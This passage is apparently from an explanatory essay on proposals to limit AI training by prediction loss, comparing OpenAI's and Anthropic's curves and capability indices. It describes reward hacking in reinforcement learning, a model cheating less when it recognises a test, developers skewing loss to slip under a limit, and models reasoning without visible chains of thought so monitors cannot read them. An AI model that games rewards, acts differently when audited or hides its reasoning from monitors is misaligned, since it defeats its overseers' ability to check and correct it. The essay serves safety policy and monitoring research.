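| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The differences in loss apply to every token, so they compound. For a file of 1,000 tokens, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the exact text about 10^100 times as probable.

According to overfeed.news's summary of his post, Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is already nearly halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra's to 0.70.

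He proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a certain milestone. For example, a company might promise not to train a model below a loss of 0.70 until its monitoring system caught a stated share of deliberately planted misbehavior. 机器之心 gives several reasons for choosing loss. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks do, and might give warning of abilities that no test has revealed yet. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own.

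However, the shape of OpenAI's curve is disputed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss. The blog's author doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of held-out data.

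The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could explain part of the flat stretch in the curve, because OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one, and two models, one using each tokenizer, predict the whole file equally well, each with a total penalty of 910 nats. The average penalty is then 0.91 nats per token with the old tokenizer and 0.96 with the new one. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the newer models from those years were better predictors than the curve suggests.

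Ord also objected to measuring the loss on code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so a model's loss on code could fall faster than its general ability grows. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), measured the losses of other companies' models on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though it doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's own models.

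Even an accurate curve doesn't show which abilities a model has at a given loss. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear where. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* made a similar complaint earlier, arguing that a loss of 0.80 bits per character on a standard test text doesn't explain why a model should be useful when one at 0.90 is mostly useless. Pachocki matched 0.76 to the mathematical results only after they had appeared, and researchers had found the loss thresholds for exam questions in smaller models the same way.

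Yudkowsky's objection is a very good reason not to use loss to rule out a particular ability, such as helping to design a virus. It is a weaker objection to a general limit. If nobody can foresee which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.70, that is a reason to set up good monitoring before training a model that reaches it.

### Models with the same loss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December by publishing his company's prediction losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

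*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, far below any of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that Claude is the better predictor. Each company could still set limits on its own scale. A single numerical limit for all companies would require a shared test text and a shared unit, such as loss per character.

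Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. To show how much this leaves out, he compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

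These are some of the figures that 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Loss (on its developer's own scale) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

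GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1, a reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher. A limit on loss can also block a lower-scoring model while allowing a higher-scoring one. If developers had agreed in advance to keep loss at or above 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the scores in the table may favor Claude. But this difference in testing can't explain the differences among OpenAI's own models.

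In the table, the models with by far the lowest losses on each scale also have by far the highest scores. But a given drop in loss doesn't always come with the same gain in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best index score to April 2024, during the years when OpenAI's loss barely moved, and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In 2026, according to the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI's loss began to fall about 4 to 10 times as fast as before, but the index didn't speed up nearly as much.

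Kaplan nevertheless prefers loss to total training computation, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define frontier models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, often much less. Better algorithms let developers reach the same loss with less computation, which weakens a limit on computation every year but would not weaken a limit on loss.

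### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, with release dates between January 2025 and July 2026 and sizes from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the perplexity of each base model, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted this formula to the models' scores on Epoch's public index:

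*score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date*

The formula fits the scores well (R² = 0.90). In it, c is the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict equally well. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the estimate of c is 52 percent of that rise, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

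If the same were true of the leading companies, freezing the loss would slow progress by about half. Over two years, the best score would rise by about 14 points instead of 27. As Ivanov says, this doesn't make the proposal bad, since half speed may be better than full speed or even about right.

He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies, and there are reasons to expect faster progress if developers could no longer lower their loss. None of the developers in his sample faced that limit, and one that did would presumably put more money and people into post-training. All 19 models were also reasoning models, so the estimate excludes jumps like the one from GPT-4o to o1. Another invention of that size would raise scores at a fixed loss much faster than 6.9 points a year.

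### What a limit would reward

A developer under a limit would also have a reason to make its model's loss look worse. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be as capable as any other model, but it has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because it gives that letter a probability of zero.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that developers make many ordinary choices that affect the loss but not the finished product, such as how quickly to reduce the learning rate at the end of training or whether to add an auxiliary loss. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company loses almost nothing by choosing the option that raises it. But to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and an auditor has a fair chance of catching a lie.

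The auxiliary losses described earlier show that this can happen unintentionally. The ones Teoh and colleagues tried raised next-token loss on web text by 0.03 to 0.04 nats but hardly changed test scores. For comparison, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.029 nats. The two figures come from different kinds of text and very different models, but they suggest that a design choice made for other reasons could move a model across a limit.

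Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If even one of them gives rewards incorrectly, a model can learn to seek a high score by unwanted means, and more intense training amplifies the effect. Companies might also move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't cover it.

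As evidence that stronger base models are safer, Kaplan compares four Claude models that entered post-training at the same time. In an automated audit of misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. He thinks more capable base models generalize better from alignment training, but he calls the evidence preliminary. An obvious weakness is that Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognizing tests. In peralice's small experiment, it cheated far less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, so its audit score may be low partly because it recognized the audit as a test.

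Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a capability index, tests of whether monitoring works, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models. This combination seems better than loss alone, and Pachocki never intended the limits to depend only on loss. The two disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss, and about whether better prediction or heavier reinforcement learning is the greater risk.

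### Reasoning without written steps

Loss may be a better guide to the narrower question of how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Many safety arguments depend on the answer, because developers look for signs of misbehavior in a model's chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI systems. They warned that it could be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

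OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined several of those decisions using two measures. The first is no-CoT capability, or how well a model performs without a written chain of thought. Researchers can express this as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks the model can do this way. The second is how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to. Base models with lower perplexity did better without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also helped. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

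According to overfeed.news's report on Pachocki's post, chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity in next-token training, because the model can't write notes before predicting the author's next token. It has to do whatever inference the token requires in a single pass through its layers, or in earlier passes over the preceding text.

The earlier text about five cups gives a list of swaps and then immediately the final order. A model that can combine 20 swaps internally has a lower loss on such texts than one that can combine only ten, so the objective rewards this ability. If a user later asks for the order after 20 swaps, the model can answer without listing the steps, and a monitor then has no steps to read.

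In the opposite case, o1 improved on GPT-4o with no change in loss, because OpenAI trained it to reason at length in writing. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki says that a monitor can observe this kind of gain if developers reward only the results of the reasoning and not the reasoning itself. He also says that OpenAI can rely on such monitoring less and less, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter without any written reasoning. So monitors can read most of the gain in ability that a loss curve misses, but the gain it captures is harder for them to see.

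Architecture determines how many consecutive steps a model can perform within a pass. A looped transformer with 50 layers that uses each one four times can perform up to 200 consecutive steps before it produces a token, with no more parameters than an ordinary 50-layer transformer. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Safety researchers had already said that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

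draganover's post also collects evidence from outside OpenAI that perplexity and no-CoT ability are strongly related. The most detailed account of its figures is in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI model, so they deserve some caution:

- The post checked the relationship on 25 open-weight models, using an alignment team's private code, documents and messages as the test text.
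- It estimated that OpenAI's unreleased model can do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes with no visible reasoning, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes.
- On one benchmark, GPT-6 Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models. In OpenAI's own analysis it looked normal because OpenAI had included Astra when fitting the trend.

Outsiders have trouble making these measurements because a company's public interface may not let them turn reasoning off. The post therefore excluded Claude models that reasoned on more than 10 percent of questions. For the other Claude models, it marked any answer with reasoning as wrong, which could understate their ability.

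A correlation across models doesn't prove that lower loss causes better unwritten reasoning. Models with lower losses also tend to be newer, and their developers may have improved post-training at the same time. Part of any fall in loss comes from remembering more facts, which doesn't require more steps of inference. But the training objective gives a clear reason to expect a causal link, and the correlation is harder to dismiss as an accident of OpenAI's training because it also appears in many developers' models.

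Evaluators who rely on written reasoning need to know whether a dangerous task takes more reasoning than the model can do without writing. If a task would take a skilled person several days, and the model can do only 25 minutes' worth of work without writing, most of the planning should still appear in its chain of thought. A decision that takes a person five minutes might not appear at all. Evaluators should therefore compare the model's no-CoT horizon with the length of the tasks they are worried about, and measure that horizon again for each new model, especially after a change of architecture.

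The same findings complicate the dispute about a limit on loss. OpenAI's study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling their chains of thought, so the shift that Kaplan predicts would also weaken monitoring. A limit on loss wouldn't fully stop no-CoT ability from growing, because looping and similar changes can increase it at the same loss. Kaplan argues that the models used as monitors will also improve with pretraining. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that read a network's internal activity as well as its words, but he still expects the extent to which developers can trust their monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.
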